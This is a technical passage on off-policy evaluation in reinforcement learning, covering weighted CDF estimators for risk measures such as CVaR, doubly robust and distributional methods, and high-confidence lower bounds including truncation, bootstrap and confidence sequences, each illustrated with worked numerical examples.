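The return is a sum of rewards, so per-decision weighting can weight each reward separately and drop the ratios of actions taken after it. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas extend this to the variance. The squared return is a sum of products of two rewards, and each product needs only the ratios up to the later of the two steps.

The indicator that a return is at most $t$ does not split up in this way. A trajectory that has earned 10 after one step may or may not finish at 12 or less, so the later ratios still matter. If rewards are never negative, a total that has passed $t$ stays above it, so an evaluator counting returns above $t$ can stop multiplying ratios at that point. A trajectory with a low return, at most $t$, still needs the full product because its total could pass $t$ at any step up to the last.

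State weighting has a similar problem, because the visit frequencies that Xie and colleagues estimate do not show which rewards came from the same trajectory. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) leaves extending state weighting to the CDF as an open problem.

One way around this is to add the running total to the state. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* does something equivalent, using the identity

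$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=q_\alpha-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(q_\alpha-G)_+\big]}{\alpha}$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. For the target policy π, this gives 4 − (0.09 × 4)/0.1 = 0.4. After a reward of $r$, the rest of the trajectory has to be compared with the threshold $q_\alpha-r$, so the expected shortfall below the threshold obeys a step-by-step equation for pairs of a state and a remaining threshold. There are many more such pairs than states. The method estimates them from fresh queries to a simulator or workflow, which an evaluator with only a log cannot make.

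### The weighted CDF

Chandak and colleagues and Huang and colleagues independently proposed the general solution in 2021, the latter for single decisions. It applies the weights to the CDF instead of the returns. The probability of a return of at most $t$ is the total probability of all trajectories that have such a return. Multiplying and dividing by β's probabilities gives

$$F_\pi(t)=\sum_\tau \Pr_\pi(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}\{G(\tau)\le t\}=\sum_\tau \Pr_\beta(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}\{G(\tau)\le t\}=\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w\,\mathbb{1}\{G\le t\}\big]$$

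where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The estimator is the corresponding average over the log:

$$\hat F(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{G_i\le t\}$$

Each record adds a step of height $w_i/n$ at its return. Chandak and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased at every $t$ and *uniformly consistent*, meaning that its largest error over all $t$ shrinks to zero as the log grows.

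The ten-record log has five As that returned 10, one A that returned 0 and four Bs that returned 4. The estimated CDF is therefore 1.8/10 = 0.18 at a return of 0, 0.26 at 4 and 1.16 at 10. The last value is the average weight in this log, and it is impossible as a probability because it exceeds 1. The evaluator can cap the estimate at 1 or divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. Both corrections introduce some bias but leave the estimator consistent.

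The next step is to compute a risk measure from the estimated CDF as if it were the true one. This is called a *plug-in* estimate. The same estimated CDF can be used for any number of risk measures. Before any repair, the plug-in estimate of the mean equals the full-trajectory estimate of 9.32.

| Method, ten records | Return of 0 | At most 4 | At most 10 | CVaR at 10% | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
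| No weights | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Weighted CDF | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1.16 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Divided by sum of weights | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| True value for π | 0.09 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The estimates of CVaR in this log are too low because one failure in six is more than A's true rate. Other logs err in the opposite direction, and on average the errors do not cancel. For returns between 0 and $D$,

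$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\int_0^D\Big(1-\frac{F(t)}{\alpha}\Big)_+dt$$

which is a convex function of $F$. By Jensen's inequality, an unbiased estimate of the CDF gives an estimate of CVaR that is on average too high, or at best exactly right. The policy therefore tends to look safer than it is. In the example, about 60% of ten-record logs contain no failure at all, and the estimated CVaR at 10% is then at least 4. In all the others it is 0. The average over all logs is 2.7, almost seven times the true value of 0.4. With 1,000 records, it falls to about 0.46.

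### Counting bad outcomes or good ones

The chance of a bad outcome can be estimated directly, by adding up the weights of the bad outcomes, or by adding up the weights of the good outcomes and subtracting the result from 1. The direct and complementary estimates always agree when the weights are equal, but they can differ under importance weighting because importance weights need not average 1. In the ten-record log, the direct estimate of the chance of a zero is 0.18. The weights of the good outcomes add up to 0.98, so the complementary estimate is 0.02. The true value is 0.09.

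The two sums, 0.18 and 0.98, add to the average weight of 1.16, so the complementary estimate is the direct estimate minus 0.16, the amount by which the average weight exceeds 1. With seven successful As and three Bs, the complementary estimate would be −0.32.

Their variances for a single record are

$$\text{direct: }\ \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w^2\mathbb{1}\{G\le t\}\big]-F(t)^2\qquad\quad\text{complementary: }\ \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w^2\mathbb{1}\{G>t\}\big]-\big(1-F(t)\big)^2$$

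For a return of 0 in the example, these are 0.154 and 0.650. If the weights are unrelated to the returns, the complementary variance exceeds the direct one by $(\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]-1)(1-2F(t))$, so the direct estimate has the lower variance for thresholds below the median and the complementary estimate for thresholds above it. With the ten-step second moment of 141 and a 9% chance of disaster, the direct variance would be about 12.7 and the complementary variance about 127.

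An evaluator concerned about low returns should therefore usually count them directly. Huang and colleagues (2022) recommend the complementary estimate for risk-averse measures of reward, but their own variance formula implies the opposite. Their advice does suit data recorded as costs, as in one of their experiments, because the bad outcomes are then the high values, which the complementary estimate counts directly.

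The rule has an exception that matters for safety. Suppose π takes a dangerous action 10% of the time and β took it only 1% of the time. The dangerous action returns 0 nine times out of ten, and the safe action never does. The chance of a zero is again 9%, but all the bad outcomes now have a weight of 10. The direct estimate has a variance of 0.89 per record and the complementary one 0.09. If the log lacks the dangerous action, the direct estimate is 0, while the complementary estimate is 0.09 because it counts the missing weight as failures. That is a good guess here, but it would be a bad one if the dangerous action rarely failed.

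Huang and colleagues (2022) suggest computing both estimates at each threshold and keeping the one with the smaller sample variance. This works when the log is long enough for the sample variances to be reliable. In the log that lacks the dangerous action, both sample variances are zero, although the direct estimate's true variance is about ten times the complementary one's, so the sample variances can't be used to choose between them. Reporting both estimates is safer, since a large gap between them shows that the average weight is far from 1.

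The choice also affects what a company should store. In *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, Bourigault and Bourigault (2026) consider an operator who wants evidence that a share $p$ of requests, say 99%, will stay within a cost budget. If the operator keeps only the weighted indicators of the requests that stayed within budget, a request that exceeded it appears as a zero whichever action caused it. They prove that, on a family of problems with rarely logged actions, any method that uses only these data needs on the order of $p/(1-p)$ times as many records as one that uses the full log, a factor of about 99 when $p$ is 99%.

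The repair takes little work and needs no new data. The operator also stores the sum of all the weights and the sum of their squares, then subtracts the totals for the good outcomes to get the totals for the bad ones. In the ten-record log, the weights sum to 11.6 and the good outcomes account for 9.8, which leaves 1.8 for the failure. The squared weights sum to 19.6 and the good outcomes account for 16.36, which leaves 3.24. These totals are enough to calculate the direct estimate and its sample variance.

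### Which risk measures inherit the accuracy of the CDF

Huang and colleagues (2021) define a class of risk measures for which a good estimate of the CDF guarantees a good estimate of the risk. A risk measure ρ is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if, for any two CDFs $F$ and $F'$,

$$|\rho(F)-\rho(F')|\le L\,\sup_t|F(t)-F'(t)|$$

The right-hand side is $L$ times the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If the estimated CDF is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one everywhere, the estimated risk is within $L\varepsilon$ of the true risk. The guarantee holds for every Lipschitz risk measure at once, because they all use the same estimated curve.

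For returns between 0 and $D$, the constants are:

| Risk measure | Constant $L$ | Largest error if $D=10$ and the CDF is within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $D$ | 0.2 |
| CVaR at 10% | $D/\alpha$ | 2 |
| CVaR at 1% | $D/\alpha$ | 20 (no information) |
| Variance | $3D^2$ | 6 |

The first constant holds because the mean is the area above the CDF, $\int_0^D(1-F(t))\,dt$, and a gap of ε over a width of $D$ changes that area by at most $D\varepsilon$. The integral for CVaR is similar but divides $F$ by α, which gives $D/\alpha$. (The 2022 paper writes $D/(1-\alpha)$, because its α is the share of outcomes outside the tail.)

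For the variance, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) bounds the change in $\mathbb{E}[G^2]$ by $D^2\varepsilon$ and the change in the squared mean by $2D^2\varepsilon$. Adding these bounds gives a looser result than necessary because the two changes partly cancel. Interpolating linearly between the two CDFs shows that the variance changes by at most $D^2\varepsilon$.

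A weighted sum of Lipschitz measures is also Lipschitz, so the class includes combinations such as the mean minus a penalty for variance. But some measures in the class have constants too large to be useful. The *entropic risk measure*, $\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta G}]$, penalises low returns when θ is negative. For θ = −1 and $D=10$, Wan and colleagues give a constant of about 22,000, so the guarantee gives no useful bound until the CDF is accurate to within 0.0005.

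Value at risk, which is a quantile, has no such Lipschitz constant. If A failed 11.1% of the time instead of 10%, the chance of a zero under π would be 0.0999 and the 10% quantile would be 4. If that chance were estimated as 0.1001, the estimated quantile would be 0, so an error of 0.0002 in the CDF would move the quantile by 4. An even smaller error could produce the same jump in another example. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, a Lipschitz risk measure of this kind integrates a smoothly varying function of $1-F(t)$, while for value at risk that function is a step.

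An evaluator can still calculate a quantile from the estimated CDF, but the quantile's accuracy depends on how steep the true CDF is there. It is often easier to fix a threshold for the return in advance, as Bourigault and Bourigault do with their cost budget, and estimate the probability of falling below it.

### How accurate the estimate can be

Huang and colleagues (2022) extend the analysis from single decisions to trajectories. With high probability, once the log is long enough, the largest error of the weighted CDF cut off at 1 is at most a constant times

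$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]}{n}}$$

They also prove a matching lower bound. For a large enough log, every estimator has an expected error of at least this order on some distribution of returns. The second moment of the weights therefore limits how accurately the whole CDF can be estimated, much as it does for the mean. In the repeated A-or-B choice, the order of the error is 0.04 for 1,000 single decisions, 0.12 for 10,000 ten-step trajectories and 1.4 for 10,000 twenty-step trajectories. The last value is uninformative as a bound, because an error in a CDF cannot exceed 1.

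The lower bound applies only if the log contains at least a constant times $w_{\max}^2/\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]$ trajectories, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. The ratio is about 900 at ten steps and 820,000 at twenty, but the constant is unspecified.

For CVaR the lower bound gains the Lipschitz constant:

$$\text{worst-case expected error}\;\ge\; c\,\frac{D}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]}{n}}$$

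where $c$ is an unspecified constant. For the 10,000 ten-step trajectories, the CDF error of 0.12 becomes an error of 1.2 times the whole range of returns for CVaR at 10%.

The extra factor of 1/α makes sense when large weights fall on the worst outcomes. Suppose π takes a risky action exactly a fraction α of the time, β took it much more rarely, and every other action returns $D$. CVaR at level α then depends only on the returns from the risky action, few of which are in the log. When the weights are close to 1, the factor overstates the error. If π and β are the same policy, about $\alpha n$ records fall in the tail and the error is of order $D/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. At α = 1%, that is a tenth of the rate in the theorem, so the theorem's constant cannot hold for every α in this case.

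CVaR is hard to estimate even in the mild two-action example. With 1,000 records, the full-trajectory estimate of the mean has a typical error of 0.27 on a true value of 8.5. The estimate of CVaR at 10% has a typical error of about 0.4, as large as the true CVaR.

### Recursive and doubly robust estimates

To combine the weighted CDF with a model, Huang and colleagues (2022) first write it as a recursion. Let $F_s(t)$ be the probability that π earns at most $t$ from state $s$ onwards, and ρ the one-step ratio of action probabilities. Then

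$$F_s(t)=\mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[\rho\;F_{s'}\Big(\frac{t-r}{\gamma}\Big)\,\Big|\,s\Big]$$

After a reward of $r$, the rest of the trajectory must earn no more than $(t-r)/\gamma$ for the total to stay at or below $t$. For example, if a patient's first treatment returns 4, the second must return 0 for the undiscounted total to be at most 4. At the end of the trajectory, $F$ is 1 if the remaining threshold is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Expanding the recursion recovers the trajectory weight times the indicator that the total is at most $t$.

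A model of the environment gives its own version of every CDF, written $\bar F$. The direct method averages $\bar F$ over the starting states in the log. The doubly robust estimator corrects the model at every step:

$$\hat F_s(t)=\bar F_s(t)+\rho\,\Big(\hat F_{s'}\Big(\frac{t-r}{\gamma}\Big)-\bar F_{s,a}(t)\Big)$$

This is the doubly robust formula for the mean, with the probability of a low return in place of the return. It is unbiased for the same reason and under the same conditions. Huang and colleagues (2021) show that, for single decisions, it also has the same protection against errors in an estimated β.

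Suppose a model for the ten-record log predicts that A returns 0 in 15% of cases and that B always returns 4. The model's estimate for the chance of a zero return under π is 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. The corrections add 0.018, so the doubly robust estimate is 0.153. For the chance of a return of at most 10, the doubly robust estimate is exactly 1, because no return exceeds 10 in the model or the records, so every correction is zero. The direct and complementary estimates are also equal when the model's probabilities for good and bad outcomes add up to 1.

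The variance for one record is 0.148 with this model and 0.146 with a perfect one. The direct weighted estimate already had a variance of 0.154, so a model reduces it only slightly here. Nearly all the remaining noise comes from the randomness of A. In the complementary estimate, most of the variance of 0.650 came from fluctuations in the weights, which the model removes.

Over many steps, the variance that remains with a perfect model equals the Cramér–Rao bound for problems whose states form a tree, as Jiang and Li found for the mean. The variance can therefore still grow exponentially with the horizon.

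The doubly robust curve may dip below 0, rise above 1 in the middle, or decrease as $t$ increases, which no CDF can do. Huang and colleagues (2022) replace each value with the largest value so far and cut the result off at 0 and 1. For the repaired curve they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_t|\hat F(t)-F(t)|\le \rho_{\max}^{H}\sqrt{\frac{72}{n}\log\frac{8\sqrt n}{\delta}}$$

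where $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest one-step ratio. This is much looser than the bound without a model, because it uses the largest possible trajectory weight instead of the second moment. For ten steps, 10,000 trajectories and δ = 5%, the formula gives 94. It falls below 1 only at about 130 million trajectories. The proof allows for the worst possible model, which can make the estimator worse than plain weighting, and so it gives no credit for a good one. A bound that depends on the model's actual error is still an open problem.

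### When some cases lack overlap

Without overlap, the direct estimate understates the chance of a bad outcome, while the complementary estimate overstates it by counting all the missing probability as bad. If β always picks B in the two-action example, the two estimates are 0 and 0.9, and the true chance of a zero, 0.09, lies between them. The range is wide because the log contains no data on A.

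Wan and colleagues use a cautious estimator for single decisions and deterministic target policies. If β would never have given a patient the treatment that π recommends, the estimator counts that patient as 1 in the CDF at every threshold, as if their return had been the worst possible. If this applies to 5% of patients, they add 0.05 to the estimated CDF at every threshold, and the estimated CVaR at 5% is the lowest possible return.

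Their error bound is the share of such patients plus a sampling term, and only the sampling term shrinks as the log grows. For CVaR at 10%, a share of 5% adds half the range of returns to the bound. A model can predict these patients' outcomes, and its error on them then replaces their share in the bound.

The approach works because a CDF lies between 0 and 1. An earlier method that estimates only the mean gives a policy without overlap an infinitely bad score, even if overlap fails for only one kind of patient. Wan and colleagues also give the first finite-sample guarantee for the weighted CDF that divides by the sum of the weights. The error shrinks with $n$ at the same rate for any Lipschitz risk measure as for the mean, so they conclude that learning a policy for such a measure takes no more data. However, the error also scales with the Lipschitz constant $L$, which is 100 times as large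 for CVaR at 1% as for the mean.

### Learning the distribution without trajectory weights

Fitted Q evaluation learns the mean return by repeated regression, and it has a counterpart for distributions. Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023), in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees*, call theirs *fitted likelihood estimation*. For a fixed horizon it works backwards:

1. At the last step, fit a model of the distribution of the reward for each state and action, choosing the model that makes the recorded rewards most likely.
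2. Move back one step. For each record, draw π's action in the next state, draw a return from the model already fitted for that state and action, and add the recorded reward.
3. Fit a new model to these sums.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the first step, then average over starting states and π's first actions.

The method works with any model that can both draw samples and calculate their probability. If the model is a normal distribution with a fixed variance, the method reduces to fitted Q evaluation.

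The theorem measures error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two distributions. If each of the $H$ fits has an error of at most ζ on the logged data, the final distribution is within $\sqrt{C}\,H\zeta$ of the true one. The constant $C$ measures how much larger the model's errors can be on the states and actions that π visits than on those in the log. Total variation distance is at least as large as the largest gap between the two CDFs, so the error in CVaR is at most $D/\alpha$ times this bound.

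This bound grows polynomially with the horizon. In the repeated A-or-B choice, $C$ is at most 1.8. With 1,000 candidate models per step and a failure probability of 5%, the guarantee for forty steps becomes informative at about 6 million recorded steps, or 157,000 trajectories. The second moment of the trajectory weights at that horizon is about 390 million.

The theorem assumes Markov states, overlap and Bellman completeness, which here means that the chosen models can represent the exact target distribution in every round. A wrong choice of state can lead to underestimating the risk. In the earlier example where an infection becomes resistant to A, the true chance that π earns nothing at either step is 4.05%. If the model leaves out the earlier treatment, its estimate of A's failure rate at the second step is 30%, but the true rate is 50% in patients who have already had A. The estimated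 chance of earning nothing is then 2.4%, whereas the weighted CDF's estimate would converge to the true value.

For trajectories that never end, Wu and colleagues measure error with the *Wasserstein distance*, which in its simplest form is the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions. They need this weaker measure because the distributional Bellman equation does not reliably shrink total variation distance.

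In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that takes a state, an action and a quantile level and predicts that quantile of the return. In each training round, they draw a random level, generate a target by adding the recorded reward to a discounted draw from the previous network, and penalise over- and underestimates in proportions that depend on the level. They prove that learning the whole distribution takes no more data than conventional methods need to learn the mean.

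Even with that result, tail risk is harder to estimate than the mean. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a Wasserstein error can grow by a factor of exactly 1/α when it carries over to CVaR. A distribution that is close to the truth on average may have nearly all its error in the worst 1% of outcomes, and CVaR at 1% could then be wrong by 100 times the average error. Because quantiles learned from logs are not equally reliable, *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a cautious correction that varies by quantile.

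*A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) also covers trajectories that never end and, like the method of Wu and colleagues, allows a return to have several components. A hospital could use such a return to track benefit and side effects jointly without first combining them into one score. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies the same kind of return and lists what an evaluator needs in order to learn its distribution from a log: Markov states, no hidden cause of both actions and outcomes, and overlap.

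## Confidence bounds on off-policy estimates

An evaluator who estimates a new policy's mean return at 0.85 still needs to know whether the true value could be 0.4. A *lower confidence bound* is a second number, below the estimate, with a guaranteed limit on how often it exceeds π's true value. At a confidence level of 95%, this limit, written δ, is 5% of the logs that β could have produced.

The 95% guarantee applies to the method across many logs, and nobody can tell from a single log whether it is among the 5% for which the bound is wrong. The guarantee depends on the same assumptions as the estimate, such as correct action probabilities and an unchanged environment. A valid bound can also be useless. For example, a lower bound of 0 is always correct if returns are never negative. A useful bound has the stated *coverage*, meaning that it is on the right side of the true value at least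 as often as stated, and is also close to that value.

### Why the standard bounds fail

This example uses the ten-step version of the A-or-B choice, with each total return divided by its maximum of 100 so that returns lie between 0 and 1. The true mean return is 0.85 for π and 0.65 for β. The log has 10,000 trajectories, and δ is 5%. The full-trajectory estimate is the average of the weighted returns $X_i = w_iG_i$. The largest possible weight is $1.8^{10}$, or about 357, so each weighted return lies between 0 and $b = 357$.

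Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest standard bound, uses only this range. It subtracts from the estimate a margin of

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} = 357\sqrt{\frac{3.0}{20{,}000}} \approx 4.4$$

which is useless for a quantity that everyone already knows to be between 0 and 1. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the weighted returns, and its margin is

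$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\,b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The true variance cannot exceed the second moment of the weights, which is 141. At that value, the two terms are 0.32 and 0.31, so the margin is about 0.63. The true variance here is 113, so the lower bound from a typical log is 0.25. This is far below β's 0.65, so it does not justify switching to π.

These bounds are loose mainly because of the range $b$, although few trajectories come near it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculated a largest possible weighted return of about 2.5 billion on a simulated driving task with 20 steps, while the largest among 100,000 trajectories was 316. A third standard bound, Anderson's inequality, replaces $b$ with the largest value in the log. But it tends to be loose when there is no long tail, and it requires a single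 behaviour policy to have collected all the data. In the ten-step example it gives about 0.20.

### Truncating large weighted returns

Thomas and his co-authors solve the problem by capping. They choose a threshold $c$ and replace each weighted return with $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Capping can only lower a value, so the mean of the $Y_i$ is at most the mean of the $X_i$, which is π's true value. Any lower bound on the first mean is therefore a lower bound on the second.
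2. Every $Y_i$ lies between 0 and $c$, so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies with $c$ in place of $b$.
3. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

$$v_\pi\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nY_i-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7\,c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\hat\sigma_Y^2$ is the sample variance of the capped values. The largest possible weight has disappeared from the formula, so the evaluator does not need to know it. The full theorem lets each trajectory have its own threshold, which helps when several behaviour policies collected the log.

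A threshold of about 37 works best in the example. It reduces the weighted returns of the ten or so all-A trajectories, which would otherwise average about 320, and leaves those of the 98 or so trajectories with nine As unchanged. The average falls from 0.85 to 0.57, but the margin falls much further, from 0.60 to 0.13.

| Bound at 95% confidence | What it uses | Typical lower bound (true value 0.85) |
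|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible weighted return | −3.5 |
| Anderson | All recorded values, including the largest | 0.20 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible weighted return and sample variance | 0.25 |
| Truncated at 37 | Threshold and sample variance of capped values | 0.44 |

A threshold that is too high loosens the bound in the same way as a large range, and one that is too low throws away too much of the mean. The evaluator cannot try many thresholds on the log and report the highest bound, because the highest of many bounds is too high more often than any one of them. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a twentieth of the trajectories to predict which threshold will give the highest bound, and compute the bound on the rest. In the example, that leaves 500 trajectories for choosing $c$. About five of them will have nine As, and more often than not none will have ten,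 so the choice will be rough, but a poor choice only loosens the bound and does not invalidate it.

Truncating weighted returns gives a valid lower bound on a policy's value, but not an upper bound. It requires weighted returns that are never negative, so an evaluator whose rewards can be negative must first shift them by a known lower limit. Rawat calls the resulting bound "a safety certificate, not a symmetric standard error". To get an upper bound, the evaluator computes a lower bound on the mean of $w(1-G)$, which equals $1-v_\pi$, and subtracts it from 1. The direction of the bound matters for risk because capping the weighted indicators of a disaster would make the disaster look rarer than it is.

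Since the proof uses only the capped values, the bound holds even when the weights have infinite variance, as they can with continuous actions. More recent methods reduce the large values smoothly. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) assumes only that the average of $(wG)^{1+\epsilon}$ is finite for some ε between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, with two normal policies whose standard deviations are 1.42 and 1, the weights have infinite variance but meet this condition for any ε up to about 0.98.

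### A rule for accepting a new policy

A lower bound on a policy's return can be compared with a baseline to decide whether to accept the policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a baseline return and an error rate δ, and the algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found". The probability that it returns a policy whose true mean return is below the baseline is at most δ.

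The algorithm uses one fifth of the log for training and four fifths for testing. On the training part, it searches for a single candidate policy, the one with the highest estimated return among those it predicts will pass the test, given the number of test trajectories. It then computes a lower bound on the candidate's return from the test part, only once, and accepts the candidate if the bound reaches the baseline.

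With little data, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training trajectories and then fail the test. The remedy is to search only among mixtures of the current policy and a new one, using cross-validation on the training data to decide how far the mixture may move. In the ten-step example, with a baseline of 0.65 and 8,000 test trajectories, π gets a lower bound of about 0.42 and fails, even though its true value is 0.85. The policy halfway between β and π, which picks A 70% of the time, has a true value of only 0.75, but its importance weights are at most 29, which keeps its lower bound high enough to pass, at about 0.67.

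The halfway policy can then collect the next log. For data from that policy, the second moment of π's weights is 5.7 instead of 141, so π itself would normally pass after another 10,000 trajectories. Thomas and his co-authors automate these repeated small steps. The error rate δ applies to each round, so the chance of at least one bad policy can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They also recommend reusing test data from earlier rounds, although the strict guarantee then no longer holds after the first change of policy, because earlier test results influence which policies are tested later. They expect the resulting error to be small compared with the caution built into the truncation bound.

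### Bootstrap bounds

In 100,000 trials on skewed artificial data, the truncation bound was never too high, although it was allowed to be in 5% of them. It is therefore more cautious than it needs to be, and a method that erred in the full 5% of trials would give tighter bounds from the same logged data.

The *bootstrap* computes a lower bound by resampling the log. It draws $n$ trajectories at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the estimate. This is repeated about 2,000 times, and roughly the 5% quantile of the resulting estimates serves as the lower bound. Thomas and colleagues use a version known as BCa, which corrects for bias and skew. On the artificial data, its error rate was close to 5% at every sample size. They call the method "semi-safe" because it would be safe if the log resembled the distribution it came from, an assumption that is false but reasonable.

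Student's t-test, their other semi-safe method, assumes that the average weighted return follows a normal distribution. In the ten-step example it gives a lower bound of about 0.68, compared with 0.44 from the truncation bound. This is just above β's 0.65, but it relies heavily on about ten trajectories.

A short log can make the bootstrap fail. In the earlier example, π takes a dangerous action 10% of the time, β took it 1% of the time, and it returns 0 nine times out of ten. If every other return is 1, π's true mean is 0.91. A log of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous action. When the log has none, the weighted estimate is exactly 1, and so is the estimate from every resample, since resampling cannot add an event that the log lacks. The "95%" lower bound is then 1, which is above the true mean of 0.91.

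The bootstrap also works with other estimators. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) applies it to a learned model of the environment and to the weighted doubly robust estimator, and finds that both need far less data than importance weighting alone. The danger with a pure model is that resampling measures the estimate's variability but not its bias. In the resistance example, the model that ignored earlier treatment converged to 15.2, while the true value was 13.76. With more data, a bootstrap interval would shrink around 15.2 until it excluded the true value. The 2016 paper derives an upper limit on this bias, but the limit is too loose to subtract from the confidence bound in practice.

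Ten years later, *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes high-confidence evaluation as relatively underdeveloped and notes that the early work dealt mainly with the mean.

### A band around the whole distribution

For risk measures, Chandak and colleagues put bounds around the whole CDF. At any fixed return $t$, the value $F_\pi(t)$ is the mean of the weighted indicator $w\,\mathbb{1}\{G\le t\}$, so any bound on the mean of a weighted quantity applies to it. They choose a few *key points* $t_1,\dots,t_K$ and compute a lower and an upper limit for $F_\pi$ at each. If the error rates of all these limits add up to at most δ, the chance that any of them is wrong is also at most δ. (This argument, the *union bound*, comes up again below.)

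Because a CDF never decreases, $F_\pi$ between two key points is at least the lower limit at the left point and at most the upper limit at the right point. These limits define two step functions, $F_-$ and $F_+$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true CDF lies between them at every return. Any set of key points gives a valid band, and Chandak and colleagues use cross-validation to find a set that gives a narrow one.

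With 1,000 records of the single A-or-B decision, an evaluator who knows that the only possible returns are 0, 4 and 10 needs just two key points, 0 and 4, because the CDF is flat between possible returns. Each point needs a lower and an upper limit, and each of these four limits has an error rate of 1.25%. The largest weight is 1.8, so the empirical Bernstein inequality works without truncation. On a typical log, the limits are 0.03 and 0.15 for the probability of a zero return (the true value is 0.09), and 0.13 and 0.25 for the probability of a return of at most 4 (the true value is 0.19).

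A lower bound on any risk measure is its smallest value among all the CDFs inside the band. For the mean, a quantile and CVaR, the curve with that value is always $F_+$, because it puts as much probability as possible on low returns. The bounds are then:

- **Mean.** The area above $F_+$, which is 4 × (1 − 0.151) + 6 × (1 − 0.250) = 7.9. The area above $F_-$ gives the upper bound of 9.1.
- **10% quantile.** The smallest return at which $F_+$ reaches 0.10, which is 0. $F_-$ reaches 0.10 at a return of 4, so the quantile is between 0 and 4.
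- **CVaR at 10%.** The integral $\int(1-F_+(t)/\alpha)_+\,dt$ from the previous section. $F_+$ is above 0.10 everywhere, so the lower bound is 0. $F_-$ gives an upper bound of 4 × (1 − 0.029/0.10) = 2.8.

1,000 records are enough to show that π has a better mean than β, whose mean is 6.5, but not which policy is riskier. The range for π's CVaR, from 0 to 2.8, still includes β's CVaR of 2.0. On a typical log, the upper bound on π's CVaR falls below 2.0 after about 2,000 records.

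All bounds from the same band hold at once, so an evaluator can report any number of risk measures without correcting for multiple comparisons. Chandak and colleagues also offer a considerably tighter bootstrap version, but it has no guaranteed coverage, and the evaluator has to compute it separately for each measure.

### Bounds around the weighted estimator

The truncation bound starts from the full-trajectory estimator, which is usually noisier than the weighted one. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, prove a bound for the weighted estimate $\hat V_{\text{weighted}}$ itself, in the case of a single decision. With probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$, for any $x\ge2$,

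$$v_\pi\;\ge\;B\,\big(\hat V_{\text{weighted}}-\varepsilon\big)-\sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}}$$

where any negative result counts as 0. For 95% confidence, $x$ is about 3.7. The term ε measures how much the estimate would change if β had drawn different actions. The factor $B$, at most 1, corrects for the weighted estimator's bias and shrinks as the policies grow further apart. The last term allows for chance in which cases entered the log.

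The evaluator calculates ε and $B$ by repeatedly drawing fresh actions from β for the recorded cases, which requires knowing β's probabilities for every action, not only the recorded ones. The proof also assumes that in each case exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. This assumption suits classification tasks, where one label is right, but excludes the A-or-B example.

### Bounds that allow repeated looks

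All these bounds assume that the evaluator fixed the size of the log in advance. In practice, an evaluator computes a bound, finds it inconclusive, collects more data and tries again. Each attempt adds another chance of error, so two attempts at 5% can have a combined error rate of up to 10%.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each log size, that are all correct at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. An evaluator can check it after every record and stop whenever it is convincing. The construction in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) works like a series of bets. For each candidate value $v'$, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that π's true mean is higher than $v'$. After $t$ records the gambler has

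$$M_t(v')=\prod_{i=1}^t\big(1+\lambda_i\,(w_ir_i-v')\big)$$

where the stake $\lambda_i$, below $1/v'$, may depend only on earlier records. If $v'$ is the true mean, each bet is fair, and a theorem by Ville limits the chance that the gambler ever reaches $1/\delta$ to at most δ. The lower bound is the smallest $v'$ at which the gambler's wealth is still below $1/\delta$.

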